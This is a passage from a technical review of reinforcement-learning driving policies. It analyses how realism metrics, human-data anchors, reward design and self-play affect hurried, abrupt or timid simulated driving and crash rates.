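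They also tried a simpler reward, the log probability of each chosen action under the human model. Used alone, it made the driving less varied, because the policy learned to favour the most typical action. Realism rose slightly when the policy always took its most probable action, but fell when it sampled from its five most probable actions. The KL penalty improved realism in both cases. The choice of reward therefore also affects which human driving serves as the reference, since the simpler reward favours one typical driver and the KL penalty preserves more of the variation in human driving.

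A low divergence means that a policy drives similarly to a model of human drivers, but that model may itself drive badly. Cornelisse and colleagues' best model of this kind, or anchor, was fitted to 30 hours of driving and finished only 67% of replay tests without colliding, leaving the road or running out of time. KL divergence also does not measure consequences, so the same difference in steering probabilities counts equally on an empty road and beside a cyclist.

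### Displacement error: path and pace

Average displacement error is the distance between a car's simulated position and its recorded position at the same moment, averaged over the drive. It is easy to compute but combines differences in route with differences in timing. For example, a car that follows the recorded route at 10 m/s but sets off three seconds early is 30 metres ahead of its recorded position.

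Cornelisse and colleagues measure differences in path and pace separately. At each step, they find the point on the human's recorded path nearest the car. The sideways error, which measures the difference in path, is the distance from the car to that point. The lengthwise error, which measures the difference in pace, is the distance along the path from that point to where the human was at that moment. Their self-play cars without a human anchor averaged 13.33 metres of lengthwise error and 2.39 metres of sideways error, so most of the difference was in pace.

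The published lengthwise figure is an average of absolute values, so ten metres ahead counts the same as ten metres behind. Telling a hurried policy from a hesitant one requires the signed value.

Displacement error can also give a better score to behaviour that no human showed. Root mean square error (RMSE), a common variant, squares the distances before averaging them. Suppose half the drivers go ahead of the pedestrian and half wait, and that after two seconds the two groups are 20 metres apart. A prediction halfway between them matches no driver, but it is always 10 metres off, for an RMSE of 10. A prediction that places the car with either group is exactly right half the time and 20 metres off the other half, for a worse RMSE of 14.1.

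This is one reason the Waymo challenge ranks entries by likelihood. Ranking them by average displacement error would give a different order. One 2023 entry had a lower error than the winner (2.1 metres against 3.9) but also a lower realism score (0.608 against 0.645).

### Faults in the realism score

Likelihood doesn't entirely solve the problem, because each scene has only one recorded future. In an example from Chang and colleagues, their policy continued straight along the road without touching the kerb, while the recorded driver turned into a parking lot. Both choices are ordinary, but the policy got a low map score. The score from a single scene can therefore mislead, and a policy that consistently makes reasonable choices different from the recorded driver's will keep losing points.

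Errors in the recordings distort the score too. In 5,000 Waymo scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded trajectories included a collision and 16.3% went off the road. The collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the dataset covers normal driving. When a recorded car appears to clip the road edge, a simulated car that stays on the road scores near zero on the off-road likelihood measure.

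Cornelisse then compared an exact copy of the recordings with an otherwise identical version without collisions or off-road events. The exact copy scored 0.82 and the version without these errors scored 0.72. The experiment shows that the score can penalise better driving, but it probably overstates how much policies gain from errors in practice. The exact copy had access to the recorded future, whereas a real entrant can reproduce only errors that are predictable from the first second, such as two parked cars whose boxes already overlap.

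The score records only whether each run contains a collision, which also has odd effects. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 runs of a perfect copy, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, losing the full weight of the collision feature. Adding all 32 collisions to a single run barely changed the score. Counting runs rather than collisions is defensible, because two cars stuck together would otherwise count as a new collision at every step. But, like the at-fault collision rate, this method ignores severity.

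Cornelisse recommends treating safety as a separate requirement and measuring human-likeness on its own. Some researchers have begun to separate the two. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites the flawless-driver result as a reason to treat the realism score as secondary, and *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports collision, off-road and red-light rates alongside the realism score.

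The score is weakest at crosswalks. Chang and colleagues note that its features suit vehicles and don't measure whether pedestrians keep to the pavement or use crossings. The red-light and time-to-collision features now apply only to vehicles. The original definition of time to collision covers only the road user a car is following, so a car heading straight for someone on a crosswalk would have no time-to-collision value. No feature records whether the car or the pedestrian went first, or how long after the pedestrian the car came through.

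### Do trajectory scores detect human-like interaction?

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, gave three prediction models three seconds of traffic from two US highways and had them predict the next five. Five seconds ahead, the models' root-mean-square error (RMSE) ranged from 4.5 to 6.2 metres. The researchers then checked whether the predicted cars behaved like the recorded ones when another car was merging.

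All three models reproduced which car reached the merging point first almost perfectly, with R² above 0.99. One of them predicts each car separately, without accounting for the others, so a high score here doesn't show that a model captures interaction. Getting the order right evidently requires little more than projecting each car's current speed.

The models had more trouble reproducing courtesy. On the less congested highway, human drivers changed lanes more often when, five seconds before a merge, they and the merging car were due to arrive within a second of each other. None of the models reproduced this difference, and the one with the lowest RMSE predicted the fewest lane changes. That model also did poorly at keeping cars at least 0.3 metres apart on the congested highway.

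The courtesy result is suggestive at best. The human effect was significant (p = 0.037) in only one of ten combinations of highway and look-back time, and the researchers examined only each model's most likely prediction, which tends to leave out less common behaviour. The RMSE finding is more secure, because the model with the lowest error did worse on other things that matter to drivers.

The realism score includes distances and collisions, so it should be a better measure than RMSE, but it may still not measure how traffic reacts. Chang and colleagues tested dozens of driving policies in log replay, in traffic made up of their own simulated cars, and in traffic controlled by an imitation model with a higher realism score. The policies' results in replay correlated less with their results among Chang's cars than with their results among the imitation model's cars. The researchers interpret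 this as a sign that Chang's cars were more reactive. Erratic traffic would also lower the correlation, so this result alone doesn't show which traffic was more human.

A more direct approach is to measure the interaction itself. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together, then used behavioural measures to compare their encounters with recordings from a real zebra crossing. The most realistic version, which gave both parties imperfect vision and limits on how they could move, also outperformed behaviour cloning on this small dataset. The comparison covers only encounters between one pedestrian and one car at a single site, but it tests how the two adapt to each other, which comparing either one's path with a recording can't do.

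## Why maximising reward produces hurried, abrupt or timid driving

Policies trained by reinforcement learning often cover a route faster than people do or change speed more abruptly. Others are timid, crawling or waiting where people would drive on. Ordinary features of the reward or the simulator can cause all of these styles, even when the learning algorithm works as intended. Stating each cause as an argument with premises helps designers, because making one of the premises false should change the driving style.

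### Hurry

Suppose a policy earns its main reward for reaching its destination, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. If driving faster adds little crash risk up to some speed, a policy that maximises discounted reward will speed up until the added risk outweighs the time saved.

In the self-play experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues (+1 for arriving, −1 for a crash, discount factor 0.99), cars took 38 steps on average without a human anchor and 64 with one. Arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.683, at the start of the drive, and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.526. Assume that the slow drive never crashes, and that the fast drive crashes with probability p at step 38, which ends the run. The fast drive is then worth (1 − p) · 0.683 − p · 0.683, and it beats the slow one as long as

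p < (1 − 0.99²⁶)/2 ≈ 0.115

where 26 is the number of steps saved. The fast drive therefore pays until its crash risk reaches about 11.5%. If the car could crash and still drive on to collect its +1, the limit would double to 23%.

This is a break-even point. The cars crash much less often than that, because the policy also gains from avoiding crashes when it can do so with little loss of reward. What matters is whether going slightly faster justifies the added risk. Saving one more step raises the value of arriving by about 1%, which offsets half a percentage point of extra crash risk, and saving a full second offsets nearly five points.

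With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a reward loses half its value every 6.9 seconds, so reaching a destination in one minute is worth about a quarter of 1% of reaching it now. People don't discount time this steeply. Cornelisse and colleagues describe human drivers as "satisficing", which means aiming for a result that is good enough. Someone who needs to be at work by nine gains almost nothing from arriving three seconds earlier, and a crash would be far worse for them than failing to arrive once.

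Designers discount future reward to help deep networks learn, not to model human impatience. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, note that nearly everyone does this, even though the textbook objective for tasks with a definite end has no discounting. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would cut the break-even risk in the example from 11.5% to 1.3%, and a factor of 1 would remove this incentive to hurry altogether. Giving the +1 at a fixed time, however early the car arrived, would also remove it, but the policy would then have to learn from a more delayed signal.

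A time penalty encourages hurry even without discounting. One of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, from *LeTS-Drive* by Cai and colleagues (2019), has a discount factor of 1 but deducts 0.1 at every step until the car arrives. A reward proportional to speed at each step encourages hurry only if the designers also discount future rewards, or if the run lasts a fixed time and a faster car can cover more road. Without discounting, the rewards over a fixed route add up to the same total whether the car drives fast or slowly, because speed multiplied by time is distance.

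The evidence that discounting causes the hurry is indirect, although the arithmetic is sound. Cornelisse and colleagues trained cars with and without a human anchor, using the same discount factor for both. Their comparison shows that the anchor slows the cars down, but not how much of the unanchored cars' hurry came from discounting.

### Cars that vanish at the goal

Some of the hurry may arise because, in several simulators, including the one Cornelisse and colleagues use, a car disappears when it reaches its goal. The goal is the recorded driver's last position in a nine-second clip, which may be in the middle of a street. Nothing after that point affects the reward, so the car isn't rewarded for arriving slowly enough to handle the next crosswalk.

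For example, take a car that starts from rest 100 metres from its goal and can accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s². If it has to stop at the goal, the quickest drive takes 10 seconds. If it disappears on arrival, it never needs to brake and reaches the goal in 7.1 seconds, by then travelling at 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h.

Chang and colleagues identify this as a reason why cars "accelerate unnaturally" in earlier self-play work. They add that the street empties as cars vanish, so driving gets easier during the run. Leaving the cars in place doesn't solve the problem by itself, because cars trained this way mostly stop dead at their goals. Chang and colleagues instead train the policy both with and without a destination, so that it also learns to drive without a goal to reach. With a human anchor, they could drop the reward for arriving without losing performance.

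*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes a more direct approach, setting both the speed limit and the goal speed to the highest speed the recorded human reached on that drive, plus a tolerance. This should block the extreme case above, but it requires putting human data into the reward.

### Abruptness

Late braking needs a different explanation, since a policy gains nothing from hard braking itself. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and steps out on one approach in ten. A driver who eases off every time might lose a second on all ten approaches. A driver who holds their speed, and brakes hard only if the pedestrian steps out, loses time on just one. Holding speed is the better strategy if the driver can react at once, the car does exactly what the driver intends, and neither hard braking nor a near miss is penalised.

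All three are close to true in Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator. The policy receives exact positions, chooses a new action every tenth of a second and can brake the car at up to 8 m/s². The reward is 0 whether the car misses a pedestrian by a centimetre or by five metres. Braking at 8 m/s² from 10 m/s, the car stops in 6.25 metres. A human who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 15 metres before the brakes come on, so a person has to slow down earlier or accept a much greater risk.

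This habit would transfer badly to a real road. The simulator lets cars brake harder than the 7.06 m/s² that Liu and colleagues give for a dry road. On that road, a car that began to brake 6.25 metres from a pedestrian would hit them at 3.4 m/s, and any delay in reacting would make the impact worse.

Even when late braking works, it has drawbacks that the reward leaves out. Knox and colleagues describe the fear passengers feel when a driver brakes later than they would like, because they briefly can't tell whether the driver has noticed the danger. They also point out that leaving an outcome out of a reward amounts to being indifferent to it. A reward that counts progress but not comfort can therefore produce high acceleration and jerk.

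Training does create some safety margin. The policy and its copies choose their actions partly at random, so a car that aims to miss by a centimetre will sometimes hit. But this margin covers only the uncertainty in the simulator. Delayed reactions, noisy positions and hidden road users should make early braking more worthwhile. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest adding noise and hiding some road users to make their policy more cautious, but they leave this to future work. The closest supporting evidence is from Wang, Dogar and Markkula, whose most realistic simulated driver and pedestrian had imperfect vision and limits on movement. That study changed more than reaction time, so the argument linking reaction delay to late braking still relies mainly on mechanics.

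The obvious alternative is to penalise harsh driving, but the effect depends on how the penalty varies with harshness. Sisask and colleagues apply a flat penalty of up to 0.01 per step above 3 m/s². At the highest setting, stopping from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 25 steps and incurs a total penalty of 0.25, equal to the reward for reaching one waypoint along the route. Braking at just under 3 m/s² incurs no penalty. If a car could brake at any rate, braking at just over 3 m/s² would incur a total of about 0.33, because the stop takes longer. A flat penalty therefore discourages moderately hard braking more than very hard braking. A penalty that grows steeply with deceleration would avoid this.

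### Timidity

The same calculation that makes a skilled policy hurry can make an unskilled one stay parked. If arriving is worth 1, a crash costs C and standing still scores 0, then without discounting, driving beats standing still only while the chance of a crash is below

1/(1 + C)

With C = 1 the limit is 50%, and with C = 99 it is 1%. In either case, a policy early in training that crashes on most of its drives earns more by not moving. Once it stops moving, it stops collecting the experience it needs to learn to drive safely, so it can get stuck not moving even though a skilled policy would earn more.

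Poor exploration can have the same effect even when the penalty is moderate. According to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), when a new policy hits things much more often than it reaches its goal, the critic's estimates of future reward can become too low, and training then makes actions such as accelerating less likely. The remedy is to give the learner enough early successes, for instance with a larger bonus for varying its actions.

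A policy can learn timid driving early in training and abandon it later. *BXRL* (2026) follows a policy as it learns to drive on a simulated highway, where collisions dominate the reward at first. In the first million steps, the policy learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane, and its survival measure rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, it was keeping to that lane more consistently, and survival had reached 0.85. It then learned to speed up, which increased collisions, but the extra reward for speed more than made up for them. This is a single example run, with training deliberately slowed down for analysis, but it shows that a policy's style can depend on when training stops.

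An older experiment produced slow and reckless drivers from the same reward. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies to turn left across heavy traffic and to drive through a roundabout. Two of the policies learned through standard algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), from a reward of +1 for arriving, −1 for a collision and a small bonus for speed. The table compares them with the best policy guided by human demonstrations, which received no speed bonus. The human demonstrated an aggressive style for the left turn. The times cover successful runs only.

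| Learner | Left turn: success | Left turn: time | Roundabout: success | Roundabout: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 64% | 13.7 s | 34% | 53.5 s |
| SAC | 78% | 11.8 s | 74% | 43.6 s |
| Guided by human demonstrations | 96% | 14.3 s | 84% | 36.6 s |

SAC rushed the left turn, cutting straight into the main road and forcing other cars to yield. Huang and colleagues concluded that PPO and a third learner, trained to imitate the demonstrations, had learned only to keep a low speed and could not stop to avoid a collision. Their slow driving was therefore not cautious. PPO's slowness appeared only in the roundabout; its successful left turns were slightly quicker than the guided policy's.

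These results are now mainly of historical interest, because each policy trained for only 100,000 steps, or less than three hours of driving. Cornelisse and colleagues trained with PPO for 20 billion steps and got cars that hurried. The finding that the reward alone doesn't determine driving style still holds, because the algorithm and the amount of training also matter.

To prevent timidity without keeping the crash penalty low permanently, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. By the formula above, a policy that crashes on 1% of drives will still drive with any penalty below 99, and one that crashes on 0.01% will do so with any penalty below 9,999. The final penalty can then reflect how bad a crash is, instead of being kept low enough for an untrained policy to learn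 to drive.

### How much crash risk published rewards tolerate

Knox and colleagues devised a way to measure how lenient a reward is. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, examined ten closely, and could do the calculation for nine. They first compared a parked car with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher score.

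Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a car to drive through a roundabout. The car earned about 5 points every tenth of a second at its ideal speed of 5 m/s, and lost 10 for a collision. A drive that ended in a crash scored 601.5, while a car that stayed parked scored −50.

For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues worked out how reliable a car would have to be for driving and parking to score the same. With p as the share of trips that succeed, this is the point where

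parked score = p · (score for success) + (1 − p) · (score for crash)

In Isele and colleagues' (2018) reward for crossing intersections, a parked car scores −1, a successful crossing 0.8 and a crash −10.1. Driving has a higher expected score than staying parked if the chance of crossing successfully is above 0.835, so the reward favours driving even if about one crossing in six ends in a crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one collision every 0.11 km.

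*LeTS-Drive*, which concerns slow driving through crowds, had the strictest of the nine rewards. A parked car scores −120, a successful trip −31 and a crash about −2,342, so driving and staying parked score equally when the chance of a successful trip is p = 0.962, or one collision every 1.02 km. (The appendix prints the crash score as −516, but the published p follows from −2,342.) Knox and colleagues estimate that this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, so under all nine rewards a car could crash more often than those teenagers and still score better than one that stayed parked.

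The comparison is rough. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, while a simulator counts every contact, and several path lengths are assumptions. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game. More importantly, the test finds the worst driver that would still score higher than a parked car. All of these rewards still give a higher score for fewer crashes, other things being equal, so a policy trained on one of them could be much safer than the test suggests. But a lenient reward leaves more room to trade safety for speed.

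Later designs differ a good deal, but they don't always raise this threshold. The reward used by Cornelisse and colleagues correctly scores a parked car (0) above a crash (−1), but driving and parking score the same when half of all trips crash. If a trip is 90 metres long, that is one collision every 135 metres, a far weaker requirement than in *LeTS-Drive*. Their cars are much safer than this because they are skilled enough to avoid most crashes without losing much time.

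*CaRL* (2025) replaced a sum of many terms with one main reward for the share of the route completed. Infractions either end the run or scale that reward down. PPO had failed to optimise a popular summed reward when trained on larger batches of experience, but it worked well with the simpler one, and the resulting policy was the best learned planner on nuPlan. The new reward made training more scalable, but it doesn't necessarily fix the ranking problem. If a crash ends the run without a separate penalty, a car that crashes halfway still gets credit for half the route, while a parked car gets none.

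Sisask and colleagues penalise a crash at 10 m/s twice as heavily as one at almost no speed, and they draw the weight of this penalty at random for each car. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 reward for reaching the next waypoint. At weights below 0.5, the car can also keep driving after the crash. Cars with such low weights are reckless by design and give the others practice, but they show how easily a reward can make a crash worthwhile.

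### Would better reward terms solve the problem?

Adding missing terms to the reward improves driving up to a point, because a policy can't take account of discomfort or fear that never affects its reward. If a policy brakes too hard, designers can add a term for jerk, and if it passes too close to pedestrians, they can add a term for clearance.

But every new term needs a weight, and together the weights determine how the policy trades off time, comfort and risk. The table shows how much extra crash risk would be worth taking to save one second under three of the rewards above. The last row uses an invented reward, measured in money, that values an hour of the passenger's time at $20 and a minor crash at $10,000.

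| Reward | Value of one second saved | Loss from a crash | Extra crash risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 9.6% of the reward for arriving | twice that reward | 4.8% |
| Isele and colleagues, without discounting | 0.05 | about 11 | 0.45% |
| *LeTS-Drive*, at 1.35 m/s | 1 | about 2,326 | 0.04% |
| Invented money reward | $0.0056 | $10,000 | 0.00006% |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 80,000. No measurement of driving can show which rate is right, because the right rate depends on how much delay people should put up with to avoid a given risk, and on who bears that risk.

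Knox and colleagues propose using money as a common unit, partly because governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If time is worth $20 an hour, saving a second would justify adding about a one-in-two-billion risk of death. Using money makes the trade-offs visible and easier to criticise, but somebody still has to decide what a pedestrian's fright is worth. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the right balance depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road, so one set of weights may not suit every drive.

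Designers have often chosen reward weights by looking at the driving that resulted. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. In a clear early example, *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to switch between an aggressive driver and a timid one, penalising both time and collisions. They balanced the two penalties so that the policy would not settle on one driver, so the mix of styles they wanted determined how heavily a crash was penalised.

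Adding terms to the reward can also do harm. Knox and colleagues found that the rewards in at least 13 of the 19 papers included rules of thumb for good driving, such as staying in the same lane, as well as the outcomes people care about. A penalty for changing lanes may make driving look calmer, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Newer systems let designers try different reward weights without retraining. Sisask and colleagues and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* use reward conditioning, as GIGAFLOW does, so one network learns many driving styles. Testing weights this way is better than guessing them in advance, but designers still have to pick a setting before the car drives, and they need some standard outside the reward to pick it by.

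Human driving data can supply that standard, but using it adds another weight to set. Cornelisse and colleagues multiply their penalty for departing from the human anchor by 0.075. A weight of zero would bring back the hurried driving, while a very high one would make the policy copy the anchor, including its mistakes.

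## Self-play drivers compared with human drivers

A policy trained in self-play can fit badly into human traffic even if its reward balances time against risk sensibly. When to yield and how much space to leave depend on what other road users expect, and in self-play the other road users are copies of the policy.

### Conventions among copies

Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road, and each can swerve left or right. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left, and otherwise they crash. If the cars are driven by copies of a policy trained in self-play, with a reward of +1 for passing and −1 for crashing, both conventions earn +1, so the reward does not favor the one that people use. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, make this point about which side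 of the road to drive on. Copies that settle on the left pass each other safely but crash when they meet a human driver who keeps right.

The same thing can happen less visibly at a crosswalk. If copies of the same policy control both the cars and the pedestrians, the cars may learn never to slow down and the pedestrians always to wait. This causes no collisions in training, so the policy is never penalized for it, but a human pedestrian who expects the car to slow down is in danger.

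Cars that share a policy can also learn to rely on each other's reflexes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that such cars may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow. A gap that is safe when the other driver responds within a tenth of a second may be far too small when that driver takes a second and a half.

Driving is partly cooperative. Cornelisse and colleagues compare it to the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, where self-play produced conventions that worked among copies of the same program but transferred poorly to human partners. Chess programs trained by self-play don't have this problem, because a strong move is strong against any opponent.

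Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured the effect in 2024. They trained simulated cars on 200 Waymo scenes, where the only reward was +1 for reaching the destination and any car that crashed was removed. They then tested the cars on 10,000 new scenes, first among copies of themselves and then among cars replaying recorded human driving.

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed drivers |
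|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with a human anchor | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Behaviour clone (the anchor itself) | 14.1% | 14.4% |

Some of the extra collisions in the second column must happen because the replayed cars don't react. But the behaviour clone crashed about as often in the same traffic as it did among copies of itself, which suggests that the self-play cars' own driving habits contributed a good deal to their extra collisions. This comparison is rough, because the clone often crashes for other reasons.

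All of these cars drove poorly by current standards. The simulator was slow, so training stopped after 140 million steps, which took five days. One objection was that a better-trained policy might drive compatibly with people without any help.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues tested this with about 140 times as much training. They first fitted an anchor to 200 recordings of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes of driving, which is 0.04% of Waymo's training set. They then froze the anchor and trained a policy from scratch for 20 billion steps, minimising

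PPO loss + 0.075 · D(anchor‖policy)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations that the policy itself gets into. The anchor can therefore pull the policy towards human choices even in places where no recorded driver ever was. The reward was the nearly minimal one described earlier. A second policy had the same training without the penalty, so the anchor accounts for the differences between the two.

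This anchor drove poorly on its own, finishing only 37% of replay tests without a failure, while the policy trained with it finished 97%. The reward evidently corrected most of the anchor's mistakes, but the anchor still changed how the policy drove.

The table gives results on 10,000 held-out scenes. SMART is an imitation model that predicts each road user's next short movement. This version learned from all 500,000 of Waymo's training scenes, or 52 days of driving by the recording cars.

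| Measure | Self-play, no anchor | Self-play, human anchor | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Arrived with no failure | 96.7% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| Average length of a drive | 38 steps | 64 steps | – |
| Error in pace (lengthwise) | 13.33 m | 5.56 m | – |
| Error in path (sideways) | 2.39 m | 1.27 m | – |
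| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

With three hours of human data instead of 30 minutes, the at-fault rate was 0.6%. SMART's arrival rate is low partly because it works from the map and past movements and, unlike the self-play cars, isn't given a destination, so its at-fault rate is the fairer comparison.

The largest change in style was in pace. The anchored cars took 2.6 seconds longer on average to reach their destination and stayed much closer to where the human driver was at each moment. They probably still drive faster than people do. Their destination is the recorded driver's last position in a nine-second clip, and they reach it after 64 steps, while a driver who keeps moving takes about 90. Cornelisse and colleagues call the correction partial.

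In the study's videos, the anchored cars follow at greater distances, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections, while the unanchored cars drive through narrow gaps and swerve around traffic. By this report's definitions, the unanchored cars look more assertive and more aggressive. But the videos are illustrations, and the study doesn't measure headways or accepted gaps, so there is less evidence on margins than on pace.

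Ten minutes of human data was too little. The at-fault rate fell to 1.4%, but total collisions rose to 3.9%, above the rate with no anchor. Beyond 30 minutes, the gains were small. An anchor fitted to 30 hours gave an at-fault rate of 0.8%, and the realism score did not improve with more data.

### Crash severity

Crashes also became milder, but the severity figures given earlier are inconsistent. The unanchored policy's collisions had a mean change in velocity of 2.10 m/s, and 23.3% of them exceeded 15 mph. Cornelisse and colleagues also report that 94.2% exceeded 1 mph and 61.6% exceeded 5 mph. Even if every collision was only just above the highest threshold it passed, the mean would have to be at least

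0.233 · 6.706 + 0.383 · 2.235 + 0.326 · 0.447 ≈ 2.56 m/s

The mean and the shares cannot both be right. The shares also don't work out to whole numbers of collisions out of the 213 and 62 the study reports, so the table may combine figures from different sets of runs. The modest difference in means between the two policies is therefore unreliable.

An error of this kind would not eliminate the difference in severe crashes. The reported shares imply about 40 to 50 collisions above 15 mph for the unanchored policy and one for the anchored policy. The hardest impact fell from 14.80 m/s with the unanchored policy to 7.36 m/s with the anchored one.

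### What the anchor made worse

With the anchor, the car left the road in 1.4% of drives, up from 0.6%. This offset the drop in collisions, so the main score, the share of drives with no failure, hardly changed (96.7% and 96.8%), even though the mix of failures did.

Part of the increase may come from the recordings. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human driver's movements, 0.8% of drives counted as off-road. This rose to 1.2% when they rounded the movements to the simulator's grid of actions. A policy that drives where people drove will have some of the same errors. Brushing a road edge is usually less serious than a collision, although that depends on whether anyone is on the pavement.

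The rate of collisions that were not the car's fault (total minus at-fault) also rose, from 0.6% to 1.3%. Traffic that does not react is more likely to hit a slower car, so this increase might disappear among real drivers, who would brake.

Some of the fall in at-fault collisions may come simply from the anchor bringing cars closer to the recorded human driver's timing. Nobody hit that driver in the recording, so a car that is always where the driver was is safe even if it ignores everyone else.

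In a further test, Cornelisse and colleagues selected the 200 scenes in which the car's recorded path crossed the most other paths. They ran these scenes with replayed traffic and with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which keep their own timing and react to the car ahead. The table shows at-fault collisions, with standard errors between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

| Policy | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
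|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Anchor from 10 minutes of data | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Anchor from 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Anchor from 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Anchor from 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART | 2.7% | – |

The anchor roughly halves the at-fault rate with replayed traffic. Its benefit is smaller and less regular with IDM traffic, as expected if timing explains part of the benefit. IDM cars also lack human driving conventions, so a policy that learned those conventions could lose some of its advantage among them.

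According to the study's text, the anchored policies keep the same lead over SMART in these scenes, but the results only partly support this. The anchored policies still finish far more drives, although their at-fault collision rates of 2.1 to 3.0% are now similar to SMART's 2.7%.

Another comparison indicates that a low collision rate in replay can come from training in replay. Cars trained directly against replayed traffic, with no self-play, had at-fault rates of only 0.2 to 0.3% in replay, lower than any anchored policy. Among copies of themselves, their rates were 0.8 to 1.2%.

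### A large imitation model as the anchor

Chang and colleagues had taken the opposite approach to the anchor in October 2025. Their method, SPACeR, uses as its anchor a version of SMART called CAT-K, which was trained on about 500,000 scenes and then fine-tuned by driving in simulation. The anchor receives the whole scene and its history as input. The policy it guides is about a fiftieth of its size, receives only information from within 50 metres, and has no memory.

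For the penalty to work, both networks must choose from the same list of actions. Chang and colleagues sorted recorded movements into 200 short pieces, each covering a fifth of a second, and had both networks choose from these. They could then compute the divergence exactly for every car at every step, without using the large model to simulate any traffic.

SPACeR penalizes D(policy‖anchor), while Cornelisse and colleagues penalize D(anchor‖policy). Suppose the anchor gives equal probability to going ahead of a pedestrian and to waiting, and the policy waits 99.9% of the time. The penalty is about 0.69 in SPACeR's order and 2.76 in the other. SPACeR therefore lets a policy settle on one of several human habits with only a small penalty, while the other order pushes it to keep all of them.

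SPACeR's order is also the stricter of the two about actions that people rarely take, as the earlier crosswalk example showed. That strictness depends on how well the anchor estimates small probabilities. If the anchor assigns an action a near-zero probability, the penalty is very large, even if the recordings just contained too few examples of that action. When Chang and colleagues used a small behaviour clone as the anchor with ordinary steering and acceleration, they had to set a minimum for its probabilities to keep training stable. They did not need one with the large model.

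In theory, SPACeR should produce more typical and less varied driving than the 2026 method, but neither study isolates this effect in its main experiment.

The table shows their results on Waymo scenes. Displacement is the smallest average distance from the recorded path among 32 simulated runs.

| Method | Cars: realism | Cars: collisions | Cars: displacement | Pedestrians and cyclists: realism | Pedestrians and cyclists: displacement |
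|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.710 | 3.8% | 12.7 m | 0.648 | 7.7 m |
| Self-play, small anchor | 0.716 | 4.4% | 12.3 m | 0.668 | 7.0 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 3.6% | 4.1 m | 0.729 | 2.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 17% | 1.8 m | – | – |
| CAT-K (SPACeR's anchor) | 0.766 | 6% | 1.5 m | – | – |

SPACeR brought cars much closer to human paths and timing but hardly changed how often they crashed. Its policy controlled every car in a scene, so each car met only copies of itself, and copies can coordinate with or without an anchor. In the 2026 study, the anchor improved safety when the other cars replayed recorded human driving. Together, the two studies suggest that an anchor helps mainly when other drivers drive differently from the policy.

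The gain for pedestrians and cyclists was larger. Without the divergence penalty, their realism fell from 0.729 to 0.607 and their displacement rose to 12.8 metres. A reward for arriving and avoiding collisions provides very little guidance on how a person on foot should move, so realistic movement depends more on the anchor.

The small anchor's weak effect is harder to explain. It raised realism for cars by 0.006 here and by 0.045 in the 2026 study. Chang and colleagues credit the strength of their large model, but their experiments make that doubtful. An anchor a tenth of the size, with a realism score of only 0.636, still produced a policy that scored 0.732. The amount of data doesn't explain the small anchor's weak effect either, since they fitted it to Waymo's full training set. The weight of the penalty is a more likely cause. Training became unstable when they raised the small anchor's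 weight above 0.01, whereas weights of up to 1 worked with the large model. The 2026 study used a weight of 0.075 and trained for 20 times as many steps.

### Varied drivers instead of human data

GIGAFLOW, Apple's simulator from February 2025, uses no recorded human driving in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discourage conventions that only work with cooperative partners by giving every road user its own reward weights, hidden from the others. A car at a junction can't tell whether the driver approaching from the left is penalized for running red lights, so a habit that relies on that driver's cooperation will often fail.

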